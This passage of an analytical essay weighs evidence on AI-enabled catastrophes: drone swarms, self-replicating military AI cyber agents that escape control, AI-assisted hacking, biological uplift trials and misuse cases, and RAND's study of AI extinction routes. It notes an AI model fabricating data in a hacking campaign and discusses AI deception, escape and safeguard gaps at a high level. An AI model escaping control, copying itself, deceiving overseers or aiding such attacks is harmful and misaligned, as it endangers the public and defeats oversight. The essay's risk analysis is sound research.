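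Kallenborn found no evidence in 2020 that any non-state group had developed a true swarm, and he thought such groups would find it especially hard to make drones coordinate. The closest example he found was in January 2018, when rebels attacked Russian bases in Syria with about a dozen crude drones. Russia said it stopped all of them and suffered no injuries, though the rebels claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher.

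Terrorists could still do terrible harm with far fewer drones. If a group launched 10,000 at a crowded city and 40% of them each killed one person, 4,000 people would die. That is more than died in the attacks of 11 September 2001, but only 0.4% of a million.

A government that wanted to commit genocide could more easily build enough drones, but it would have less need of them. The killers in Rwanda in 1994 murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, mostly with machetes and small arms. But that genocide needed many thousands of people who were willing to kill their neighbours, while a government with autonomous drones might need only a few technicians. Needing fewer human helpers is the strongest part of Russell's case, and it would still hold if drones were no deadlier than rifles.

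Russell has considered a partial ban that would allow autonomous tanks and submarines but forbid weapons below a minimum size. He compares it to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Inspectors could measure a drone's size more easily than its autonomy, which, as Kallenborn notes, exists mainly in its code. But manufacturers trying to make smaller and cheaper weapons would constantly push against a size limit.

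### The argument about military cyber agents

Autonomous weapons need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so even a drone that escaped human control could do only so much damage. Software has no such limits. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that this makes AI hackers the greater danger. They use "military AI cyber agent" for a system that plans and carries out cyber operations with no human involvement. When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. Their argument has six premises:

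1. AI tools can already perform almost every stage of a cyberattack.
2. A state can combine these tools into one agent that works by itself.
3. States will want such agents, aim them at power, water and fuel supplies, and deploy them before testing them fully.
4. An agent that escaped its owner's control could spread copies of itself across the world.
5. Defenders could not find and remove every copy.
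6. The resulting damage would be catastrophic.

For the first premise, Dubber and Lazar use a standard model that divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal. They cite AI tools for the first six and call the last one the weakest link, because an agent must decide what to do in a messy real network. The evidence is uneven, since some of their examples are laboratory demonstrations and others are cases in which state hackers only asked a chatbot for help. They regard the second premise as an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve long before anyone builds a superintelligent AI.

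The third premise is that states have motives to build such weapons. They already threaten one another's infrastructure because the threat of civilian deaths is a powerful way to coerce an opponent. A small country that cannot afford nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", a digital counterpart of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system. Fear of falling behind could lead states to use such systems too early. These motives are plausible, but a government would also have reason to fear a weapon that might attack its own power stations.

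The fourth and fifth premises contain most of what is new in the argument. A single copy of an agent would be easy to shut down, but an agent with many copies, or with its parts spread over many machines, could replace whatever defenders removed. Dubber and Lazar accept that slow and unreliable connections would limit how well a scattered agent could reason, but they expect engineers to overcome this within a few years. However, large AI models need powerful computers, and there are far fewer of those than the "billions of potentially vulnerable devices" they mention.

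The fourth and fifth premises would not apply to a state that ordered an attack, since it would not need the agent to escape. That makes deliberate use more likely than the full scenario in one respect. But the state could call off the attack, and it would have to expect retaliation, including a conventional or nuclear response.

Dubber and Lazar dispute the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work unsupervised. They argue that software can interpret computer networks much more easily than a battlefield, and that even simple programs have caused enormous damage. WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017 that could not adapt, together cost more than $14 billion. They answer the objection that defenders would notice such large programs moving around by pointing to companies that failed to notice thefts of hundreds of gigabytes. They also doubt that a treaty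 would help, because states can easily hide cyberweapons and someone might leak or steal one.

They say much less about the sixth premise. Their definition of catastrophe requires only "enormous losses", and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, is near the bottom of their scale. Their only worked example is an agent that disrupts an election, which would be a serious attack on a democracy but might not kill anyone.

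### What AI hackers have done so far

The evidence for the first two premises has grown since Dubber and Lazar wrote. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's account, Claude did 80–90% of the work and people made only a few important decisions in each attack. The hackers got into a small number of the targets.

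The campaign is better evidence that AI can automate hacking than that it can cause destruction. Its purpose was to steal information, and people chose the targets. Claude also sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up data, which supports the objection that autonomous agents are fragile. A spy can check a false report and try again, but an agent that acts on false data while attacking a power station might fail or reveal itself.

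Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far they get on their own through a simulated 32-step network attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts in April 2026. A newer version did so in six of ten in May.

With only ten attempts each, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The test is more informative about how small improvements add up over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, and one that finished 60% of the time would succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time. A model that made slightly fewer mistakes could therefore complete twice as many attacks. Likewise, a defence that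 slightly reduced the chance of success at every step could prevent many attacks.

In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Such a model is close to the agent Dubber and Lazar describe, except that their agent can also survive by copying itself. The designation is again a company's judgement of its own model, and it does not measure how many people an attack could kill.

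### From a broken network to mass death

The worst cyberattacks so far have harmed businesses much more than people. NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russia's military, started in Ukraine and spread around the world within hours. It paralysed the shipping company Maersk. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, helped by a copy of essential data in Ghana that a power cut had kept offline. WannaCry forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya might count as a financial catastrophe, but neither attack is known to have killed large numbers of people.

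Cyberattacks on power grids are a better test. In December 2015 hackers cut power to roughly 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Russia has since caused much longer blackouts in Ukraine with missiles and drones, which damage or destroy equipment that engineers must repair or replace.

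To kill a million people, a blackout would have to be long and very deadly. In a country of 50 million people where 1% die in a normal year, about 1,370 people die each day. If a nationwide blackout doubled that rate, it would take two years to cause a million extra deaths. If it raised the rate tenfold, it would take 81 days. The rate might rise that much if clean water, food distribution and hospitals all failed at once, but people would leave the worst areas, other countries would send help, and engineers would restore some services long before 81 days had passed.

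An attack that damaged machinery would be much more dangerous than one that only switched it off. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, and few countries have many spares. Software can break equipment, as the Stuxnet program did when it wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site before its discovery in 2010, but its makers designed it for one particular plant. To cause a national blackout lasting months, an attacker would have to damage many different systems at about the same time. AI could help by adapting an attack to each of them.

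Manual controls and offline copies limit the harm even if defenders never find the intruder. Dubber and Lazar therefore want operators to divide their networks into separate parts, keep equipment that people can run by hand, and store important records on paper. Security experts have recommended most of this for years, but the cost has kept many operators from doing it. A company that has replaced its experienced staff with automated controls may also lack people who can run the equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian engineers did in 2015.

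### Whether defenders gain as much

The main reason for optimism about AI hacking is that defenders can use the same tools. A software company can use AI to find and fix flaws in its code before anyone exploits them. The company also has advantages that attackers usually lack, such as access to the source code and the right to change it.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help repair software flaws as well as find them. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for automated systems that do both. The systems found 54 of the flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43.

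A fix for a software flaw doesn't protect users until they install it. WannaCry exploited a flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for two months earlier, and NotPetya used the same flaw a month after WannaCry. Many victims had not installed the fix.

AI could make this delay more dangerous. Suppose a water company can safely install two software repairs a month, and AI raises the number of serious flaws people discover in its software from one a month to ten. The company used to keep up, but now it would fall behind by eight repairs a month, even if the software's makers issued each one on the day the flaw was discovered. Attackers need only one unrepaired flaw. They can also use unreliable tools more freely than defenders can, as Scharre warns, because a failed attack does them little harm, whereas a bad repair could shut down the water supply.

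The balance is therefore likely to differ between defenders. A large technology company can update its own servers quickly and may become safer as AI improves. Power and water companies often run equipment for decades and cannot easily stop it to install updates, so for some years AI may help them less than it helps their attackers.

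## Does AI remove the barriers that have kept biological and chemical attacks rare?

A group planning a biological or chemical attack has to make a physical substance and release it among people, whereas an AI hacker can do all its damage through a network. Very few groups have tried such an attack, and none has come close to killing a million people. AI models now answer written questions about virology better than most experts do. In the one large laboratory trial so far, however, they gave beginners only slight help, if any, and they cannot supply a laboratory or a reason to kill. AI has greatly weakened the knowledge barrier but left others in place, so the most worrying people are those who already have the training and a laboratory.

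### The attacks so far

Abi Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. In 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If that is right, the attacker already had expert knowledge, years of practice and regular access to the bacteria, and a chatbot could have added little. The other incidents on Olvera's list killed nobody. In one, in 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon made about 750 people ill with salmonella in the hope of swaying a local election.

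Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though the cult had trained scientists, hundreds of millions of dollars and its own buildings. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, and as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with either. The anthrax its members released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its nerve agent, sarin, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, counting victims who died years later. Transformer suggests that the subway attack could have killed hundreds, and possibly thousands, if the cult had released the sarin as it first planned.

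These failures support both sides of the argument about AI. A knowledgeable adviser might have caught the mistake of releasing a harmless strain, so better advice might have made the cult more dangerous. But the cult already had scientists to advise it, and its biological programme still failed. Secrecy, haste and poor management can ruin a project even when somebody in the group knows the science.

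The record also suggests that chemical weapons, which cannot multiply as a virus can, are a less likely route to catastrophe than biological ones. Killing a million people would take about 71,000 attacks as deadly as the one in Tokyo. Even Iraq's air force killed at most about 5,000 people when it attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons in 1988.

The absence of past disasters is weak evidence about how likely rare ones are. If the chance of an attack that killed a million people had been 1% a year, the probability of 40 years without one would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. At 5% a year, it would be about 13%. The record is therefore evidence against such attacks being easy, but it is quite compatible with a risk of 1% a year. It also covers very little time in which attackers could have used capable AI.

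### Why specialists think attacks are rare

Olvera, writing for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, interviewed biosecurity specialists with decades of laboratory experience. They told her that biological weapons are hard to make and work poorly as weapons. An attacker cannot control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and cannot vaccinate their own side without attracting attention. For almost any goal, a bomb, gun, chemical or cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable. AI also makes those weapons easier to use, so in Olvera's view it does not yet give people much reason to switch to biological weapons.

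This reasoning fits attackers with political goals better than the few who want indiscriminate death. A group that hopes to bring down civilisation may not care that it can't control whom a disease infects. But most terrorists have narrower goals, so this barrier still reduces the number of people who would try.

AI affects the barriers very differently:

| Barrier | Could AI lower it? |
|---|---|
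| The weapon is hard to control and may harm the attacker's own side | Not at present |
| The science is difficult | Yes, and it already has for written problems |
| Laboratory work takes practical skill, or tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing | Perhaps slightly so far; robots could eventually replace some of it |
| Few people have a suitable laboratory, the right materials and enough time unobserved | Mostly not, though AI can help with planning |
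| A long project needs organisation and secrecy | Yes, but it helps with other kinds of attack as well |
| Few people want to cause mass death | No, though Olvera warns that economic upheaval could leave more people angry enough |

Two specialists estimated for Olvera how many Americans could misuse the published genetic code of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND began with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students. He narrowed that group to those with the necessary equipment and skills, assumed that only about a third of them would work out the method, and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000. Including private companies might multiply that by 1.5 to three.

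Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, began with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and industry scientists, and ended with 40 to 70. He assumed that one in ten knows how to complete a particularly difficult step, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in 100 could work there unsupervised for long enough. For his lower starting figure:

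*400,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 40*

AI could change the assumption about knowledge but not the other two. If it taught everyone the difficult step, Montague's figure would rise from 40 to 400. If it explained the method to everyone in Sharkey's calculation who would not have worked it out, his figure would roughly triple. On these assumptions, AI could multiply the number of capable people by three to ten. That is a large increase, but it is smaller than the uncertainty about how many people could do this without AI, because the two estimates already differ by a factor of about 100.

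The two men disagreed mainly about how hard the difficult step is and whether colleagues would notice the work, and a chatbot can't settle the second question.

Olvera thinks public debate exaggerates the danger because the people who understand it best mostly work in laboratories and government and do not write about it. Advocacy groups fill the gap, and they have reasons to focus on the worst cases. Olvera may be right, but because the specialists do not write about the danger, their view is hard to check, and outsiders have to rely on a few interviews.

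### How well models answer virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known measure of AI models' knowledge of laboratory virology. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The questions describe practical laboratory problems and ask what went wrong or what to do next.

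Experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the results from 2025. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Strict scoring helps explain why the experts' score is so low for a multiple-choice test. Each question lists several statements, and an answer earns credit only if it identifies every true statement and no false ones. A person who guessed would be right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

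SecureBio has since tested an unreleased model that beat every earlier model on the same test. Models can therefore give a great deal of sound advice on fixing laboratory problems, including some that virologists once learned mainly from experience. The test doesn't show whether someone without that experience could use the advice.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this by giving people with little or no experience of complex biology access to several leading models. On the virology test, novices with the models scored 27.7%, experts scored 22.2%, and novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. However, only ten people took the written tests, alternating between working with and without the models, and the experts had no more than 30 minutes for each question.

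Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets of tasks. That figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference look larger to most readers than it is. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large improvement.

One exception suggests that much of the improvement came from help with finding sources. On a long virology problem, novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, which was not a meaningful difference. Everyone had received the most important scientific paper beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the models' advantage because participants no longer had to find the right source. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this test alone cannot show that models help only with searching.

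In several tests, the models alone did better than novices using them. For example, the models alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices often failed to ask the right questions or accept good answers. They could therefore gain more from the same models by getting better at using them.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered the participants, because 89.6% of those using models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. But this doesn't show that the safeguards would fail a direct test. Many of the questions also resembled ordinary research, which developers want their models to help with.

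### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site tested whether such help carries over to physical work. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the researchers, presents the trial as a direct answer to whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not do otherwise, which written tests had left open.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to leading models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus. The models came from OpenAI, Google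 and Anthropic and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people (6.6%) in the internet group. The models belonged to much the same generation as those that Zhang and colleagues tested, so the difference between the two studies probably has more to do with the tasks and the participants than with the models:

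| Task for novices | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Long virology problem, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row can rule out very little because so few people succeeded. If one more person with models had succeeded and one fewer without them, the counts would have been five and four, and the models would have seemed to help. Hong and colleagues estimate that people with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models making success only about a quarter as likely, or more than twice as likely.

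Five people in the internet group succeeded. The researchers' statistical test would have shown a significant benefit from models only if at least 13 people in the model group had succeeded, which is 2.6 times the internet group's success rate. The test could easily have missed a real doubling of the success rate, even though a doubling would matter for security.

The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks, but both groups did far worse. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

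The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. It estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate implies about an 86% chance that AI helps at all, and makes a benefit of more than 2.6 times unlikely. The trial provides no evidence that gains multiply across tasks. A 1.4-fold gain applied independently to each of three tasks would produce a total gain of nearly threefold, but the statistical model put the gain for the core tasks at just 1.32.

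The clearest benefit was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among those who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. People with models also got further through the other tasks, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. With more time, some of them might have finished tasks they had only partly completed.

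The internet group's results also raise doubts about the barriers, because some tacit knowledge may be easier to pick up than specialists think, even without AI. Specialists often cite growing cells as work that people must learn from a teacher, yet more than half of the beginners in this group managed it without a teacher or a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Other parts of the work proved much harder than the researchers had expected, and on one task the models often recommended the wrong materials.

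Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist. Participants had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and no need to hide. They did not have to combine the tasks into one project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Other features made the work harder. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, could not study at home, and had only four hours of training in how to use AI. Two-fifths of those with access to AI models never gave the models a picture of their work.

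Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. But even a large gain in a future trial may not mean an equally large rise in risk. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold gain in a repeat of the trial with only a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

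*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for novices is the wrong thing to measure, because help for experts will come first and matters more. The trial by Hong and colleagues included no experts, so its weak result for novices does not show that LLMs would give little help to a trained scientist with a laboratory.

### What software can design

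Chatbots mostly provide information that scientists already know. A more distant fear is that AI will design something worse than any known pathogen. In 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing AI tools could design simple biological molecules, including toxins, but could not design a wholly new virus. They also stressed that someone would still have to physically make anything the tools designed.

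Later that year a team at Stanford used AI to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. A researcher in AI and bioengineering notes in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, that the team had removed viruses that infect people from the model's training data. Only about 5% of the designs worked, and every one that did was at least 92% identical to a virus found in nature. Scientists also had to do a good deal of work by hand to turn the designs into living viruses.

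The experiment narrows the limit that the National Academies described but does not remove it. Software can now design a working virus that does not exist in nature, but only by rearranging and altering natural ones. A virus that can grow is not necessarily dangerous, and no program can reliably predict whether a new virus would spread among people.

The success rate of designs matters because testing is expensive. The War on the Rocks essay reports that about one protein in 1,000 designed to attach to a given target worked in 2022, compared with about half in 2025. To have a 95% chance of finding one that worked, a team would have to test about 3,000 designs at the 2022 rate but only five at the 2025 rate. If designs for whole viruses improve in the same way, much smaller teams could attempt such work, though they would still need skilled people and a laboratory.

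AI agents can increasingly run parts of the design process by themselves, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Besides helping laypeople, this automation could let experts test far more designs.

Biologists disagree about how much of this matters. The War on the Rocks essay names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, two AI specialists with experience in designing viruses, among those it considers dismissive. It describes the dismissive view as holding that AI will add nothing to what the best human experts can do, and that even states could not gather the expertise to make a designed virus. The essay argues against this view, so its summary may not be fair to them.

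The essay also rejects the opposite prediction, that a superintelligent AI will invent a virus far worse than anything known, and instead expects AI to help moderately skilled people change existing viruses. Tens of thousands of workers already have the manual skills to grow a virus, and the author recalls producing live poliovirus as a 19-year-old intern. But an intern in a professional laboratory has equipment, colleagues and an employer who knows what the project is.

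On this view, the danger for the next few years resembles that of natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, and the main defence is preparing for viruses that scientists already know. The author also wants laws requiring companies to check synthetic DNA orders, because DNA is the one supply that shows which virus a customer is working on. Slowing down the leading chatbots would help less, since the most important design tools are specialised programs that cost far less to build. This middle position fits the evidence best because it accounts for both the rapid progress in design and beginners' poor results in the laboratory.

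### The scientists who used Claude

The trials tested volunteers, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides rare evidence of what scientists with possible links to state programmes ask a model to do. In its five biological cases, working scientists used Claude for research that could also support weapons development, though Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

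| Research | What Claude did | Did the safeguards stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Virus research planned for a military institute | Edited research documents | They blocked help with the funding application, but not the later editing |
| Virus research with possible implications for pandemics | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | They kept the researcher to Anthropic's weaker models |
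| Virus research at a laboratory associated with a state | Drafted a whole funding application in about an hour | No; the research was about weakening a virus |
| Toxin research with the stated aim of finding new medicines | Helped to build a catalogue and design software | Mostly not |
| Toxin research in a national programme | Helped with design work and progress reports | Mostly not |

Anthropic judges that the help in the second case was limited and mostly clerical. It says its classifier let most of the toxin research through by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. Many specialists have a greater fear of professionals doing new research that could lead to either a medicine or a weapon, and the cases show that a classifier designed to stop novices will not catch them.

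Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic makes a more limited claim, that the cases are evidence that scientists linked to hostile states want to use its models for sensitive research, and says explicitly that they are not evidence of an imminent threat.

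The five cases in Anthropic's report show what people want from Claude, but not whether Claude can help them make a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* states that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but in Anthropic's report that phrase refers to its tests of the models.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who campaigns against research that makes pathogens more dangerous, has collected reactions from other experts, including Kevin Esvelt. Esvelt said that none of the cases was evidence of an imminent attack, but that they worried him very much in light of other weaknesses. The United States relies on foreign raw materials for medicines and vaccines, and many Americans have lost trust in vaccines and in the institutions that would respond to an outbreak. His concern seems to be as much about the country's ability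 to cope with an attack as about what the five scientists were doing.

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the report what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know the researchers' publications, the institutions and their funding, and whether there was other evidence that the country had an active programme. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot make those checks.

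Other scientists played down the cases. Kristian Andersen, who studies how viruses evolve, called the research at the centre of the first case just basic research, and objected to AI companies deciding which science is too dangerous. The virologist Marc Eloit said scientists could have achieved every example he had seen in the report without AI, though he accepted that AI puts the work within reach of more people. Anthropic's report does not answer his first point, about uplift, because nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got without Claude.

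Wain-Hobson replies that the users tried to hide their identities, which honest scientists would not do. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned, so a scientist there who wanted help with a cancer drug would also have had to hide their identity. In a separate check of 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Stronger evidence comes from the fifth case, in which the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports. That could be a sign of a secret programme or of ordinary confidentiality.

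The report's clearest example of people using AI to make a weapon involves missiles rather than biology. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three missile projects, one of them for a missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon.

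This case fits the fear of AI as a technical adviser, since the group could bring each failure back to the model and try again. But its members already had hardware and some expertise, and Claude replaced a team of programmers. Feedback would also be much slower in biology. A missile team sees immediately when a rocket misses, but a person making a biological weapon may not learn for weeks that something has gone wrong, and could not test the weapon on a population without starting the attack.

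## How severe the outcomes could be, and what the probability estimates rest on

A successful biological attack might kill a dozen people or many millions, so its harm can't be inferred from how hard it would be to carry out. The same is true of a nuclear war. Research suggests that either could kill far more than a million people, but that extinction would be very hard to cause even on purpose. The probabilities are much less certain. Published estimates range from one in 10,000 to more than one in five, partly because they refer to different events, and nobody can check them against a record of similar disasters.

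### Whether an AI could kill everyone

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill all humans, not whether it would try. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They suspected that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for anything to kill them all. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

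Vermeer and colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear states together have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI fired them at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

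A pandemic worried them more. If a pathogen infected all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99% of them, the number of survivors would be:

*8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000*

Vermeer, a RAND researcher, thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 alive, a pathogen would have to kill all but one person in about two million. But even a less lethal pathogen would leave survivors scattered. If it killed 99.99 percent of people, a town of 50,000 would have about five survivors, who would have to feed themselves and find other people. The RAND team also thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost completely lethal. The main obstacle to extinction would then be communities that cut themselves off from the rest of the world. The team could not rule out extinction by this route or say whether it was likely.

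Deliberate warming came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles, but certain industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study, reports that the team called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would help cause it. Someone would have to make the gases on an enormous scale without international monitors noticing.

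According to RAND, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. It would need the last because it would still have to kill the survivors after most of the people who run power stations had died.

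The study, as quoted by The Sociable, concludes that extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

### What changes when the attacker is human

Governments at war usually want to win, or at least to survive. If RAND is right about intent, a war started by a false warning or a bad recommendation from software is very unlikely to kill everyone, though it could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

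A terrorist who wanted to kill everyone would face a problem that an AI would not, because any attackers who survived would be living humans themselves. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) notes that Aum Shinrikyo hoped to kill everyone except its several thousand members. Vermeer thinks about that many people could revive the species, so even this apocalyptic cult was not aiming at extinction in the strict sense. A group that did want everyone dead would have to keep hunting for remote survivors while its own members were dying.

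Critics have replied that RAND considered only three known methods, while an AI much cleverer than RAND's researchers might find others. They also argue that an AI would not have to kill everyone directly. Germany killed about 1,150 people when it bombed Rotterdam in 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of some nine million, surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

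This is a serious reply to the claim that no AI could ever cause extinction, because examining three methods can't rule out every other method. The reply is weaker when the actor is human. A terrorist has to use a method that he understands or that an AI can explain to him, and he has only one lifetime to use it. A dictator who gained control of the world would probably want to keep people alive so that he could rule them.

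But the list of known methods can grow for human attackers too. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how leading biologists called in 2024 for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life. Nobody has made one, but the biologists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop them. If that fear is justified, a future attacker could have an option beyond RAND's three.

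Experts disagree widely about how likely engineered pathogens are to cause human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two researchers who consider it extremely unlikely, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk at about one in 30 over the next century. Ord's figure also includes disasters that some people survive but from which civilisation never recovers, which may explain some of the gap.

Mass death on a smaller scale is less speculative because it has happened before. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The same share today would be 82 million to 410 million people, and at least 95% of humanity would survive.

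### Famine after a nuclear war

The deadliest result of a nuclear war might be hunger. Smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields could rise into the upper atmosphere and dim sunlight for years, ruining harvests even in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists call this a nuclear winter.

In 2022 Xia and colleagues estimated that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The first figure is striking because India and Pakistan have only a few hundred warheads. But in 2019 Reisner and colleagues predicted that fires from a nuclear war would produce less soot and spread it less widely, making the effects milder. ÓhÉigeartaigh presents this as an unresolved disagreement between teams of modellers.

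In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent assessment of the environmental effects of nuclear war, as Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* The resulting study, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), finds major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage between the explosions and their effects. It recommends that American agencies organise systematic comparisons of the competing models. The Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

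Uncertainties at several stages can multiply into a much larger one. The amount of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere depends on how much material burns, how much of it turns into soot, and how much of the soot rises high enough. If each of these could be half or twice the best estimate, the final amount could be from an eighth of the best estimate to eight times as much. The number of deaths would depend on further uncertainties, such as how much food countries had stored and whether they kept trading it.

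This dispute matters much less to whether a nuclear war would be catastrophic than to whether it would cause extinction. If the estimate for an American-Russian war were 100 times too high, famine would still kill 50 million people, besides those the explosions killed. If the estimate is correct, about three billion people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh therefore considers it unlikely that a nuclear war would cause extinction directly, but warns that it would severely weaken the world's ability to cope with other threats. RAND similarly noted that after any collapse that left a small surviving population, the next disaster might kill the survivors. An unintended war could contribute to extinction in this way, but only if a second disaster followed before people recovered.

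### What 272 experts estimated

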